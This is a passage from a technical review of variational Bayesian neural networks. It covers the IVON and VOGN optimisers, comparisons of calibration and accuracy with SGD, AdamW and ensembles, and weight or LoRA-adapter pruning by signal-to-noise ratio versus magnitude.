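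With ResNet-18 on ImageNet, VOGN reached 67.4% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for Adam and 67.8% for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method for such networks. VOGN's probabilities were better calibrated by the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. The ECE was 0.029 for VOGN, 0.064 for Adam and 0.067 for SGD.

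Sampling the weights limited overfitting. When Osawa and colleagues ran the same optimiser without sampling, training accuracy rose from 73.9% to 85.3%, but validation accuracy fell to 65.8% and the ECE rose to 0.128.

VOGN needs extra computation to square each example's gradient, because standard software returns only the average gradient of a minibatch. This raised the time for an ImageNet epoch from 44 seconds to 76. The method also included adjustments that change what σ means. To allow for data augmentation, Osawa and colleagues counted each CIFAR-10 image as ten images and each ImageNet image as five. For CIFAR-10 this amounts to tempering with T = 0.1, which makes σ about three times smaller wherever the data outweigh the prior. A damping constant, added to stabilise training, limited how large σ could become.

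### IVON step by step

Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON) removes the need for separate squares. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, give an algorithm that repeats these steps for every weight:

1. Draw w from q and compute the gradient ĝ of the average loss on a minibatch.
2. Estimate the curvature: ĥ = ĝ × (w − μ)/σ².
3. Update the running gradient: g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ.
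4. Update the running curvature: h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ).
5. Set ḡ = g/(1 − β₁ᵗ) at step t, because g started at zero.
6. Update the mean: μ ← μ − α(ḡ + δμ)/(h + δ).
7. Update the standard deviation: σ ← 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

In these formulas, δ is the weight decay and λ is the number of training examples, whereas earlier sections used λ for a curvature. The prior's precision is λδ.

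Step 2 relies on ĥ equaling the expected curvature on average, which the integration by parts in the section on what σ measures shows. In the one-weight example with μ = 0.5, the curvature is 4 and ĥ is 4ε². A draw of ε = 1.2 gives 5.76 and a draw of 0.5 gives 1, but the average over many draws is 4.

The estimate can also be negative. If μ is 0.4 and σ is 0.0486, a draw of ε = 1.2 gives ĥ ≈ −4.1, although the true curvature is still 4. Enough negative estimates could make h + δ negative, and step 7 would then have no real solution. The last term in step 4 prevents this. Write a for the current value of h + δ, and b for the change that an ordinary running average would make. The new value is then

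½ [a + (a + b)²/a]

which is never less than a/2. With a = 1 and b = −1.5, an ordinary average would give −0.5, while this formula gives 0.625.

The information about σ is no less noisy than in Bayes by Backprop, because ĥ is the likelihood gradient for σ, divided by σ. IVON reduces the noise by averaging ĥ over a very long time, with β₂ usually around 0.99999. In the earlier example of a unit with 1,000 inputs, the gradient for a single σ had a standard deviation 32 times its average. A running average with this β₂ would eventually reduce the standard deviation to about 0.07 times the average.

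Step 6 is a Newton step, which divides the gradient by the curvature, whereas Adam divides it by the square root of an average of squared gradients. Since h sets both σ and the step size, an error in h affects the means as well as the standard deviations.

Shen and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the curvature, using ResNet-20, a small image network, on CIFAR-10. Squaring the minibatch gradient gave 88.8% accuracy, squaring each example's gradient gave 92.4%, and IVON's estimate gave 92.6%. IVON's estimate used 363 MB of memory, compared with 645 MB for squaring each example's gradient. Training ResNet-20 took 0.38 hours with IVON, AdamW (a common variant of Adam) or SGD, and 0.68 hours with VOGN. For language models of 125 and 355 million weights, training took about 20% longer with IVON than with AdamW.

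### The starting value still matters

Because the averaging is so slow, the starting value of h still affects the running average at the end of training. With β₂ = 0.99999, it has a weight of 14% after the 200,000 steps (200 epochs of 1,000) that Shen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and 37% after the 100,000 steps they used for their language models.

If a weight in the CIFAR-10 network never affects the loss, its σ should return to the prior's value, 0.316 with the settings used. Instead, it rises only from 0.0063 to about 0.017 during training. A small σ from IVON can therefore mean that training was too short for the effect of the starting value to fade, not that the data constrain the weight.

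The starting value, h₀, also has a large effect on the predictions. This table gives the ResNet-20 results, with each h₀ converted to the σ it implies:

| h₀ | Starting σ | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.129 | 9.9% | 0.003 |
| 0.01 | 0.044 | 86.7% | 0.102 |
| 0.1 | 0.014 | 92.3% | 0.039 |
| 0.5 | 0.0063 | 92.7% | 0.007 |
| 5 | 0.0020 | 92.3% | 0.033 |

In the first row, the noise prevented the network from learning anything, so it gave each of the ten classes a probability of about 10%. These predictions are well calibrated but useless for telling the classes apart.

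Slow averaging may also explain part of IVON's success. In both over-pruning and the collapse of wide networks, σ values return to the prior, and IVON delays that return. Shen and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, IVON works well partly because it does not reach the optimum of its objective.

### Training from scratch

Shen and colleagues trained language models with the GPT-2 design on 49 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, for which lower is better:

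| Weights | AdamW | IVON |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 18.1 | 17.9 |
| 355 million | 14.5 | 14.1 |
| 773 million | 13.0 | 12.6 |

For the largest model, the difference between IVON and AdamW is about 0.03 nats per token. Averaging the predictions of more than eight sampled networks lowered IVON's perplexity further. These were the first large language models trained from scratch with a variational method, although the largest, with 773 million weights, is small compared with today's leading models. The comparison may favour IVON slightly, because its settings came from a search on a smaller model while AdamW's came from earlier work.

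On ImageNet, IVON trained ResNet-50, which has about 26 million weights, to 77.5% accuracy with an ECE of 0.022. AdamW reached 75.2% with an ECE of 0.066. SGD is the stronger baseline for these networks, and the next table compares it with IVON, both with every weight set to its mean and with predictions averaged over 64 samples. Each cell gives accuracy and then ECE:

| Network and dataset | SGD | IVON, means only | IVON, 64 samples |
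|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.6%, 0.038 | 77.3%, 0.035 | 77.5%, 0.022 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 74.5%, 0.113 | 74.5%, 0.152 | 75.1%, 0.021 |
| ResNet-18, TinyImageNet | 61.4%, 0.138 | 62.4%, 0.150 | 62.7%, 0.019 |
| ResNet-20, TinyImageNet | 51.1%, 0.020 | 50.7%, 0.020 | 50.9%, 0.060 |

On ImageNet, predicting with IVON's means alone gives about four-fifths of its accuracy gain over SGD, so most of that gain comes from how IVON trains rather than from averaging at test time. Averaging accounts for most of the improvement in calibration. On CIFAR-100, the means alone were worse calibrated than SGD, and averaging reduced ECE from 0.152 to 0.021.

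Averaging does not always help. In the last row, it worsened the calibration of a small network. On a film-review dataset, a small recurrent network was 89.6% accurate with its mean weights and 87.7% with sampled weights.

Shen and colleagues suggest that training with noise helps because it favours flat minima, where the loss rises slowly in every direction. For small σ, the expected loss is approximately

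L(μ) + ½ Σᵢ σᵢ² × (curvature of weight i)

so two solutions with the same loss at their means can differ in expected loss, and the flatter one is better. This argument doesn't require a separate σ for every weight. Noise of one fixed size also penalises curvature, and none of their ablations compares it with the learned variances.

### IVON in newer settings

Researchers have used IVON to fine-tune and merge language models, recognize speech, and answer questions about images. *Practical Bayesian Inference for Speech SNNs* (Abdennadher and Garner, 2026) applies it to spiking networks, whose units send all-or-nothing pulses. A tiny change in a weight can add or remove a pulse, so the loss changes abruptly. Averaging over weights should smooth it.

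On a dataset of 35 spoken commands, accuracy rose from 77.0% with Adam to 79.9% with IVON, and the ECE fell from 0.022 to 0.013. On spoken digits, accuracy rose from 98.1% to 99.5%, which reduced the errors from about 40 to about 10 in 2,088 recordings. However, Abdennadher and Garner changed more than the optimiser, so the gains may not all come from learning the variances. They trained the Adam networks with dropout and minibatches of 128, and the IVON networks without dropout and with minibatches of 16 or 32. They also froze the running averages in the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations. Shen and colleagues had found that these layers work poorly with IVON.

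Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, used IVON to fine-tune two models that answer questions about images. The models could decline to answer when their confidence was low. The researchers calculated the confidence score by averaging the probability of the chosen answer over 64 sampled networks and subtracting the standard deviation. Two answers with the same average probability of 0.9 but standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.15 would score 0.88 and 0.75.

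This score worked better than the average probability alone when errors were heavily penalized. The advantage over AdamW was largest when at most 1% of accepted answers were allowed to be wrong, and even one sampled network was often more reliable than the AdamW model. Wieczorek and colleagues found no consistent benefit from subtracting the standard deviation when they used Monte Carlo dropout, which leaves dropout on at test time and averages several runs. They suspect this is because dropout does not learn its distribution over the weights.

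### Comparisons with ensembles and Monte Carlo sampling

A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained separately from different random starting points, whose predictions are averaged. No weight in it has a σ. The next table compares ensembles and other methods on CIFAR-10, using Shen and colleagues' results for ResNet-20. The log loss is the average negative log-likelihood on test images, and lower is better:

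| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 91.9% | 0.288 | 0.040 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 91.1% | 0.289 | 0.053 |
| Laplace, last layer only | 91.5% | 0.284 | 0.033 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.9% | 0.242 | 0.008 |
| SWAG | 92.5% | 0.230 | 0.024 |
| VOGN | 92.4% | 0.226 | 0.008 |
| IVON | 92.7% | 0.219 | 0.008 |
| Ensemble of five SGD networks | 93.6% | 0.198 | 0.014 |
| Ensemble of five IVON networks | 94.4% | 0.179 | 0.029 |

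SWAG fits a Gaussian to the weights that SGD passes through late in training. Bayes by Backprop and IVON used the same family of distributions and the same starting σ, and neither used a cold posterior, so the difference in their results is probably due to the optimiser. Both did poorly in Cheng and colleagues' later comparison, which had a limited tuning budget, so IVON's position in this table may depend on careful tuning.

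The ensemble of five SGD networks had better accuracy and log loss than a single IVON network, but took five times as much computation to train. Combining five IVON networks improved both measures again, though the ECE rose. A Gaussian captures uncertainty around one solution, while an ensemble captures uncertainty across several solutions.

IVON was better than SGD and Bayes by Backprop at telling unfamiliar images, photographs of house numbers, from CIFAR-10 pictures, and about equal to VOGN and SWAG. On CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage such as blur, IVON did best of these methods when the damage was mild, but SWAG was clearly better when it was severe.

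A method can predict well without closely matching the predictions of the exact posterior. Izmailov and colleagues compared the predictions of several methods with those from their long Hamiltonian Monte Carlo runs, which stand in for the exact posterior. Deep ensembles matched the Monte Carlo predictions more closely than standard mean-field inference did, even though mean-field inference learns a variance for every weight and deep ensembles learn none.

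An ensemble of networks trained with an early version of IVON won a 2021 competition to match such Monte Carlo predictions. On CIFAR-10, it chose the same class as the Monte Carlo reference for 78.7% of test images, compared with 77.8% for the second-placed entry, an ensemble of SWAG networks. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) reports more accurate posteriors from ensembles of 50 networks with dropout than from ordinary ensembles or from MultiSWA, an ensemble built with stochastic weight averaging. Dropout adds noise without learning a σ for each weight.

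Matching the exact posterior may not be the right goal for every use. The Monte Carlo networks outperformed ordinarily trained networks and deep ensembles on standard test images, but they generalised surprisingly poorly when the test data differed from the training data.

### Fewer variances, or correlated ones

If separate variances are not essential for good predictions, a simpler description of the uncertainty might work equally well. The last-layer Laplace method keeps σ values only for the final layer and fixes all the other weights. In the table above, it improved calibration slightly over SGD, but much less than IVON did. This result comes from one post-training method on one network, so it doesn't rule out better designs in which only some weights are random.

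The low-rank method from *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* builds each weight matrix from two thin matrices and learns a mean and σ for every entry of those. On a film-review task with a small transformer, the network type used in language models, it gave these results:

| Method | Trained numbers | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 19.8 million | 75.2% | 0.552 |
| Low-rank posterior | 1.5 million | 80.6% | 0.527 |
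| Ordinary network | 9.9 million | 81.2% | 0.490 |
| Ensemble of five | 49.6 million | 82.5% | 0.434 |

The low-rank posterior had a thirteenth as many trained parameters as Bayes by Backprop but was far more accurate. Neither was as accurate as an ordinary network on this task.

The results were different for detecting unfamiliar data. Networks trained to forecast air pollution in Beijing were tested on whether they were more uncertain about data from Guangzhou. The score was the probability that a random Guangzhou example received higher uncertainty than a random Beijing example, so guessing gives 0.5. Bayes by Backprop scored 0.49, the low-rank posterior 0.71 and the ensemble 0.73. But only 31% of the true pollution values fell within the ensemble's prediction intervals, compared with 79% for both Bayesian methods. In a third test, on intensive-care records, the low-rank posterior detected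 unfamiliar patients best, while the ensemble predicted deaths more accurately.

These gains could come from the correlations that the low-rank method introduces or from its smaller number of parameters. Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, argue that deep networks don't need explicit correlations between weights, because independent weights in successive layers produce correlated effects.

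In the earlier example of two weights on equal inputs, the exact posterior fixed the sum of the weights but left their difference uncertain, which independent Gaussians could not reproduce. They can if the network has an extra layer with two linear hidden units. One unit computes half the sum of the inputs and passes it on with weight 1. The other computes the first input minus the second and passes it on with a random weight v. The inputs then have effective weights of 0.5 + v and 0.5 − v. If v has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.71, each effective weight has the correct marginal standard deviation, and their sum is always 1.

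Farquhar, Smith and Gal proved that a linear network with independent weights can produce correlations between any two effective weights if it has three or more weight matrices. They also proved that in a wide enough network with two hidden layers, some mean-field q approximates any posterior over predictions arbitrarily closely. In deep convolutional networks, they found no significant difference between SWAG with and without correlations.

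Their theorem shows that a good mean-field q exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. In the example, every weight except v needs a tiny σ, which adds several nats per weight to the KL term. Coker and colleagues proved that in many wide networks the q with the lowest training loss is unaffected by the data, even though better ones exist. The example also shows that predictions can be correct even when the σ values don't match the exact posterior's uncertainty about any weight in a shallower network.

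Even in standard mean-field training, the product of two thin matrices closely approximates each layer's σ values, as described earlier. Swiatkowski and colleagues also measured how replacing the σ values with such an approximation after training affects the predictions. With rank 1, each σ is the product of one number for its input and one for its output unit. With rank 2, it is the sum of two such products. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

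| σ values | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 83.5% | 0.495 | 0.048 |
| Rank 1 | 81.7% | 0.658 | 0.164 |
| Rank 2 | 83.2% | 0.503 | 0.054 |

A rank-2 approximation of the standard deviations worked almost as well as the full set. When the network was trained with rank 2 from the start, accuracy on MNIST stayed at 96.8% with about half as many trained parameters, but accuracy on film reviews fell from 79.5% to 78.2%. The means had no comparable low-rank structure.

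The curvature formula suggests why the matrix of σ values is close to rank 1. For one example, the curvature of a weight is the square of its input multiplied by the curvature of the loss with respect to the total input of its output unit. If these two quantities vary independently across examples, the average curvature is also a product of two numbers, one for the input and one for the output unit. The matrix of σ values then has rank 1 where the data outweigh the prior. The prior and any dependence between the two quantities add smaller corrections.

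To the extent that this holds, a weight's σ depends mostly on how active its input is and how sensitive the loss is to its output unit. Two weights with the same input and the same output sensitivity would have similar σ values even if one had a mean of 0.5 and the other a mean of zero, so their signal-to-noise ratios would differ.

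## Pruning by signal-to-noise ratio

Pruning a trained network means permanently setting some of its weights to zero to reduce the memory and computation it needs. For networks with a learned μ and σ, the usual rule is to rank the weights by signal-to-noise ratio, |μ|/σ, and remove those with the lowest ratios. Magnitude pruning, the standard rule for ordinary networks, ranks them by |μ| alone. Pruning is therefore a reason to learn σ only if ranking by the ratio works better than ranking by |μ|.

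### What the ratio estimates

Graves derived the rule from q. Removing a weight fixes it at zero, which should do little harm if zero is a plausible value under q. He divided the density of q at zero by its density at the mean, where it peaks. For a Gaussian this gives exp(−μ²/(2σ²)), which depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio. The result is 0.61 when the signal-to-noise ratio is 1 and 0.01 when it is 3.

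He also suggested that weights with a signal-to-noise ratio below about 0.83 should be safe to remove. The density of q at a randomly drawn weight averages about 0.71 of its peak, and the density at zero is at least that high when the ratio is below this limit.

The same rule follows from an older method called Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun, Denker and Solla published in 1990. It estimates how much the loss would rise if one weight became zero and the others stayed the same. Close to the best weights the loss is roughly quadratic, so the rise is half the curvature times the squared weight. Since 1/σ² is the curvature plus the prior's precision,

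SNR² = μ²/σ² = μ² × (curvature + 1/σp²)

This is twice the Optimal Brain Damage estimate, with weight decay counted as part of the loss. When the data outweigh the prior, the two methods rank weights in nearly the same order. The rankings can still differ because σ reflects the average curvature over q, whereas Optimal Brain Damage uses the curvature at the trained weights. The connection is explicit in IVON, where SNR² = N(h + δ)μ² for N training examples, running curvature h and weight decay δ.

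Half of SNR² is therefore an estimate, in nats, of the damage from removing one weight. It can disagree sharply with magnitude:

| | Weight A | Weight B |
|---|---|---|
| μ | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| σ | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 1 | 10 |
| Estimated rise in loss if removed | 0.5 nats | 50 nats |

Magnitude pruning removes B first because its mean is smaller, but pruning by signal-to-noise ratio removes A first because the loss is much less sensitive to it.

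Removing a weight can lower the expected loss if predictions come from sampled networks. In the quadratic approximation, the noise in each weight adds half a nat to the loss on average. Fixing the weight at zero removes that noise but adds SNR²/2, which is less than half a nat when the SNR is below 1.

The ratio is also less sensitive to scale than magnitude is. In the earlier example of a rescaled ReLU unit, magnitude pruning would remove the outgoing weight long before the incoming one, although the two have the same ratio and matter equally to the function.

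### Pruning without retraining

The best-known test of the rule is on MNIST. Blundell and colleagues took a network with two hidden layers of 1,200 units, trained with the mixture prior, and removed weights in order of their ratios without any further training:

| Weights removed | Weights left | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 million | 1.24% |
| 50% | 1.2 million | 1.24% |
| 75% | 600,000 | 1.24% |
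| 95% | 120,000 | 1.29% |
| 98% | 48,000 | 1.39% |

With 95% of the weights removed, the network misclassified 129 of the 10,000 test digits instead of 124, a difference that could easily be chance. With 98% removed, it misclassified 139, about as many as the full-size dropout network (136). Storing the 120,000 weights left after 95% pruning takes 240,000 numbers, a tenth of what an ordinary network of the original size would need, not counting the record of which weights remain.

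The ratios formed two peaks, with the 75% cut-off between them. The error began to rise only after pruning passed that gap, which Blundell and colleagues took as a sign that the ratio is related to test performance.

However, "Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks" does not report magnitude pruning on the same network, so the table shows that most of the weights were unnecessary but not that σ helped to find them. The mixture prior pulls many means very close to zero, and magnitude pruning would remove those weights early too. Over-pruning during training may also have switched off many units before any weights were deleted.

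Later experiments on other networks also lack a comparison between pruning by this ratio and pruning by weight magnitude. Fortunato and colleagues, for example, applied the rule to their language model, a recurrent network with two layers of 650 units. They could set about 80% of its weights to zero with little effect on validation perplexity. They also used the mixture prior and did not retrain the network.

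Sharma and Jennings (2020), in *Bayesian Neural Networks at Scale*, trained image networks with millions of parameters on up to 128 nodes of a supercomputer, but tested pruning only on two small MNIST networks. Accuracy stayed the same until they removed about 80% of the weights in the convolutional network and about 60% in the fully connected one. Removing 70% of the fully connected network roughly halved the time for one sampled prediction. They did not compare their results with pruning by weight magnitude either.

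Pruning affected the uncertainty of some predictions more than others. For some digits, removing more than 90% of the weights hardly changed the distribution of the predicted probability across sampled networks. For one image of a 5, the unpruned network nearly always gave the right answer a probability close to 1. After about 90% pruning, some sampled networks gave it a probability near 1 and others near 0, a change that test accuracy alone can miss.

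*Weight Pruning and Uncertainty in Radio Galaxy Classification* (2021) tested pruning by signal-to-noise ratio and by Fisher information, a measure of curvature. Fisher information alone could not remove many weights effectively, because many of its values were close to zero. Combining it with weight magnitude allowed the removal of up to 60% of the weights. Pruning by either the signal-to-noise ratio or the combined rule slightly reduced the model's uncertainty. The formula for SNR² would predict that Fisher information alone performs poorly, since curvature does not measure how far a weight is from zero.

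A follow-up, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Approaches to Radio Galaxy Classification* (2022), used the ratio to prune only the fully connected layers, which held about 85% of the network's weights. Pruning only these layers is also common in ordinary convolutional networks.

### Correlated weights and retraining

The estimate SNR²/2 assumes that every other weight keeps its current value. In the earlier example of two weights on equal inputs, each with a ratio of about 5, removing one raises the loss, including weight decay, by 12.4 nats. Removing both raises it by 49 nats, twice the sum of the separate estimates, because neither weight is left to compensate for the other.

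But if w₂ is retrained after w₁ is removed, it takes over almost all of w₁'s function, and the loss rises by only 0.25 nats. The mean-field ratio overestimates this increase fifty-fold. The ratio based on the exact marginal standard deviation is 0.7, and half its square gives the correct increase. For any quadratic loss, the mean-field ratio measures the damage without retraining, while the marginal ratio measures it after the other weights have fully adjusted.

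*Compact Bayesian Neural Networks via pruned MCMC sampling* (2025) calculates the ratio from posterior samples instead of a mean-field q, prunes the network and then samples again. Its standard deviations include the effects of correlations between weights, to the extent that the sampler has explored them, so they are closer to the marginal values. Marginal values suit this method because sampling again lets the remaining weights readjust.

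Graves measured the effect of retraining on his speech network. He removed every weight whose ratio was below a threshold, recorded the error, and then trained the remaining weights further:

| Threshold | Weights left | Error after pruning | Error after retraining | Retraining epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 23.8% | not retrained | 0 |
| 0.01 | 77.4% | 23.8% | 24.0% | 972 |
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 23.9% | 23.3% | 351 |
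| 0.2 | 30.9% | 23.9% | 23.7% | 740 |
| 0.5 | 22.3% | 24.0% | 23.3% | 125 |
| 1 | 16.3% | 24.5% | 24.1% | 403 |
| 2 | 11.5% | 28.0% | 24.5% | 335 |

The error barely changed at thresholds up to 0.5 and rose quickly above that, which fits the suggested safe limit of 0.83. At a threshold of 2, retraining recovered 3.5 of the 4.2 points lost.

At two thresholds, the retrained network's error was half a percentage point lower than the original's. Longer training is probably not the reason, because 972 more epochs with most of the weights still in place did not reduce the error. Graves suggested that pruning makes the gradients less noisy, since the program no longer samples the removed weights. But the error at a threshold of 0.2 was 23.7%, higher than at the thresholds on either side, so some of the differences must be due to chance.

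The removed weights carried very little information. At a threshold of 0.5, the remaining 22% of the weights took about 69,000 bits to describe, compared with 74,000 for the whole network. Graves kept 11.5% of his weights at his highest threshold, although Blundell and colleagues later wrote, incorrectly, that he had pruned at most 11%. He did not compare his method with pruning by weight magnitude.

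### Does σ add anything to the magnitude?

Kuhn, Weyrauch and colleagues (2026) compared the two rules in *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. The lottery ticket hypothesis holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that can reach the same accuracy when trained alone from its original starting weights. To look for this smaller network, they trained the large one, removed the lowest-scoring 20% of its weights, reset the rest to their starting values and trained again. They repeated this for 20 rounds, which left about 1.2% of the weights.

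The experiments used CIFAR-10 with two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG11, and a small vision transformer, ViT-tiny. Each network had a learned μ and σ for every weight and was trained with the KL term multiplied by 0.1. The pruning scores were |μ|/σ, |μ| and √(μ² + σ²). Under the last score, a smaller σ makes a weight more likely to be removed, on the view that a small σ indicates little uncertainty that the weight should be near zero.

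For ResNet-18, pruning by |μ|/σ and by |μ| gave similar results, with accuracy falling gradually as more weights were removed. For VGG11, none of the three scores was noticeably better than the others. For ViT-tiny, pruning by either |μ|/σ or |μ| raised accuracy until half the weights were removed, and accuracy fell only after 90%, but pruning by √(μ² + σ²) made it decline steeply. Except for √(μ² + σ²) on ViT-tiny, the choice of score hardly affected calibration. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that pruning should rely mainly on magnitude and only secondarily on σ.

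The failure of √(μ² + σ²) supports part of the theory. This score would remove weight B from the earlier table before weight A, although the quadratic estimate is that removing B would increase the loss a hundred times as much. *A Scale Mixture Perspective of Multiplicative Noise in Neural Networks* (2015) argued, from an analysis of dropout-like noise, that the signal-to-noise ratio was the wrong criterion. The ViT-tiny result suggests that if σ is used at all, a large σ should make a weight more likely to be pruned, as it does in the ratio.

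The results may be similar partly because |μ| varies much more than σ. The logarithm of the ratio is log |μ| − log σ, so the term that varies more has the greater influence on the ranking. If the means in a layer follow a Gaussian around zero, log |μ| has a standard deviation of 1.11, which corresponds to a factor of three. If σ typically varied by a factor of 1.5, independently of μ, the logarithm of the ratio would have a correlation of 0.94 with log |μ|. The two rules would then disagree mostly about weights near the cut-off.

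The experiment may also understate what σ can contribute. It retrained the networks after every pruning round, but the mean-field ratio estimates the damage from pruning without retraining. Every σ in a layer started at the same value, 1% of the scale of the initial means. If the σ values stayed close to that value, the ratio would rank the weights within a layer almost exactly as |μ| does.

For the convolutional networks, the choice of individual weights to remove may not have mattered much. Kuhn and colleagues randomly shuffled which weights were removed within each layer, keeping each layer's share of removed weights the same. ResNet-18 and VGG11 still reached accuracy comparable to that of the original selection, so any score that divided the pruning sensibly between layers would have done about as well. Shuffling clearly lowered the accuracy of ViT-tiny, however.

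They also tested whether choosing which weights to remove requires σ. They pruned ordinary networks by magnitude, copied the surviving weights into Bayesian networks as the means, and trained those networks once. For ResNet-18 and VGG11, the accuracy was comparable to that from pruning with the ratio in every round, but for ViT-tiny it was lower than that of the ordinary pruned network. A Bayesian training run took about three to six times as long as an ordinary one, so this method reduced the total time by up to half.

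These results come from one dataset of small images. The error bars show variation between repeated predictions from the same trained network, not between separate training runs, so small differences between the rules could be due to chance. Larger versions of the same architectures (ResNet-110, VGG19 and ViT-base) showed the same general pattern as pruning increased.

### Choosing adapter components in a language model

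Chen and Garner (2024) separated the effects of |μ| and σ more fully in *A Bayesian Interpretation of Adaptive Low-Rank Adaptation*. They studied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which fine-tunes a large model by keeping its weight matrices fixed and adding to each the product of two thin trained matrices. The width of the thin matrices, called the rank, determines how many parameters each pair has.

Standard LoRA gives every adapter the same rank. An extension called AdaLoRA starts with about 1.5 times the intended total rank and removes the least important components during training, so some adapters end up with a higher rank than others. Each component consists of a scaling number and two vectors. AdaLoRA removes a component by setting its scaling number to zero but keeps the vectors, so the component can return later.

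AdaLoRA normally scores importance by sensitivity, the absolute value of a weight times its gradient, with some smoothing. Chen and Garner trained with IVON instead of Adam and tried several scores based on μ and σ. Their model was DeBERTaV3-base, a language model with 86 million weights, and they tested it on the eight tasks of the GLUE language-understanding benchmark. The table gives average scores over five runs:

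| Method | Rank 2 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|
| IVON, signal-to-noise ratio | 89.23 | 89.01 |
| IVON, magnitude of μ | 89.18 | 89.06 |
| IVON, ratio for the absolute value of the weight | 89.11 | 89.09 |
| IVON, sensitivity | 88.97 | 89.00 |
| IVON, 1/σ | 88.95 | 88.86 |
| Adam, sensitivity | 88.98 | 89.09 |
| Adam, fixed-rank LoRA | 88.54 | 88.59 |

The ratio was 0.05 points better than magnitude at rank 2 and 0.05 points worse at rank 4. Differences this small mean little, since doubling the number of trained parameters from rank 2 to rank 4 lowered the ratio's score by 0.22, although more capacity should not hurt.

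The third row gives another indication of the noise in the averages. Its score is the mean of |w| divided by the standard deviation of |w|, where w is a weight drawn from q. This score always rises with |μ|/σ, so the two scores rank single weights in the same order, and their rankings can differ only when AdaLoRA combines the scores of a whole component. Yet their averages differ by 0.12 at rank 2 and 0.08 at rank 4, more than the averages for |μ|/σ and magnitude differ.

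On the four tasks with the most training data, pruning by the ratio scored slightly higher than pruning by magnitude at both ranks, by 0.02 and 0.07 points. Chen and Garner suggest that magnitude does well on small datasets because σ needs more training steps to become accurate. This is plausible because IVON averages slowly.

Among the IVON scores, 1/σ alone gave the lowest average. The gap was clearest on QQP, a task of recognising duplicate questions, where 1/σ scored 91.3 at rank 2 and 91.2 at rank 4, compared with 91.7 and 91.8 for the ratio. On a language-inference task, the ratio and magnitude distributed the ranks among the adapters similarly, while 1/σ spread them almost evenly. Chen and Garner concluded that magnitude is the main indicator of importance.

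They also noted that 1/σ still beat fixed-rank LoRA, which they took as evidence that a weight's uncertainty is related to its importance. This evidence is weak, because the two methods also differ in optimiser, adapter structure and whether they start with extra components. A version of AdaLoRA that removed components at random would have separated the effect of 1/σ from the effects of these differences.

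Sensitivity and the ratio give good results for similar reasons. IVON's 1/σ grows with the square root of the curvature, and this square root is roughly the typical size of a weight's gradient. The ratio |μ|/σ is therefore close to a weight multiplied by its gradient. IVON already tracks σ, so using the ratio made training 10% faster than standard AdaLoRA with Adam.

This was also a mild test of pruning, because it removed only a third of the components and continued training the rest. A good pruning score has less room to outperform others here than when most of a network is removed at once.

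### Removing the most uncertain adapter weights

Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, pruned using σ alone. Their method, IVON-LoRA, trains the adapters with IVON and then, in each adapter matrix, sets the 10% of weights with the largest variance to zero, without retraining. The adapters are already small, so the pruning is meant to improve predictions.

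They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion weights, on six sets of commonsense questions. They compared IVON-LoRA with AdamW and with BLoB, a 2024 method that applies Bayes by Backprop to one of the two thin matrices in each adapter. The results are averages over the six datasets, with ECE in percentage points:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 79.5% | 18.7 | 1.74 |
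| BLoB, means only | 80.1% | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| IVON-LoRA, means only | 80.8% | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| BLoB, 10 samples | 78.4% | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON-LoRA, 10 samples | 80.7% | 10.1 | 0.65 |

IVON-LoRA was the most accurate method, and BLoB was the best calibrated. Sampling improved the calibration of both, but it lowered BLoB's accuracy by 1.7 points and IVON-LoRA's by only 0.1. IVON added less than 1% to the time per training step.

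The improvement from 79.5% to 80.8% combines the effects of the optimiser and the pruning, because the AdamW adapters kept all their weights. On seven GLUE tasks, unpruned IVON-LoRA averaged 88.1, compared with 87.6 for LoRA with AdamW, so the optimiser can help without any pruning.

Cong and colleagues tested the pruning separately by removing between 0% and 50% of the weights. Removing a small share clearly improved calibration, while accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly. At every level, removing the most uncertain weights gave better accuracy and log-likelihood than removing weights at random, so the variances contain information about which weights the adapter can lose.

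Pruning had a larger effect on mathematics problems, where it was essential to IVON-LoRA's gains over AdamW. The researchers fine-tuned another model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on GSM8k, a set of school-level word problems, and took a majority vote over many generated answers. With 32 answers per problem, accuracy was 66.9% for AdamW, 68.3% for IVON-LoRA's means and 68.7% for answers from four sampled networks. With 512 answers, the sampled networks' lead over AdamW grew to 3.7 points.

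Their explanation is that sampling very uncertain weights can disrupt the model. This agrees with the earlier calculation that removing a weight with a signal-to-noise ratio below 1 lowers the expected loss of sampled networks. But pruning improved results even when each weight was set to its mean, which involves no sampling noise, so it must also help in some other way, perhaps by reducing overfitting.

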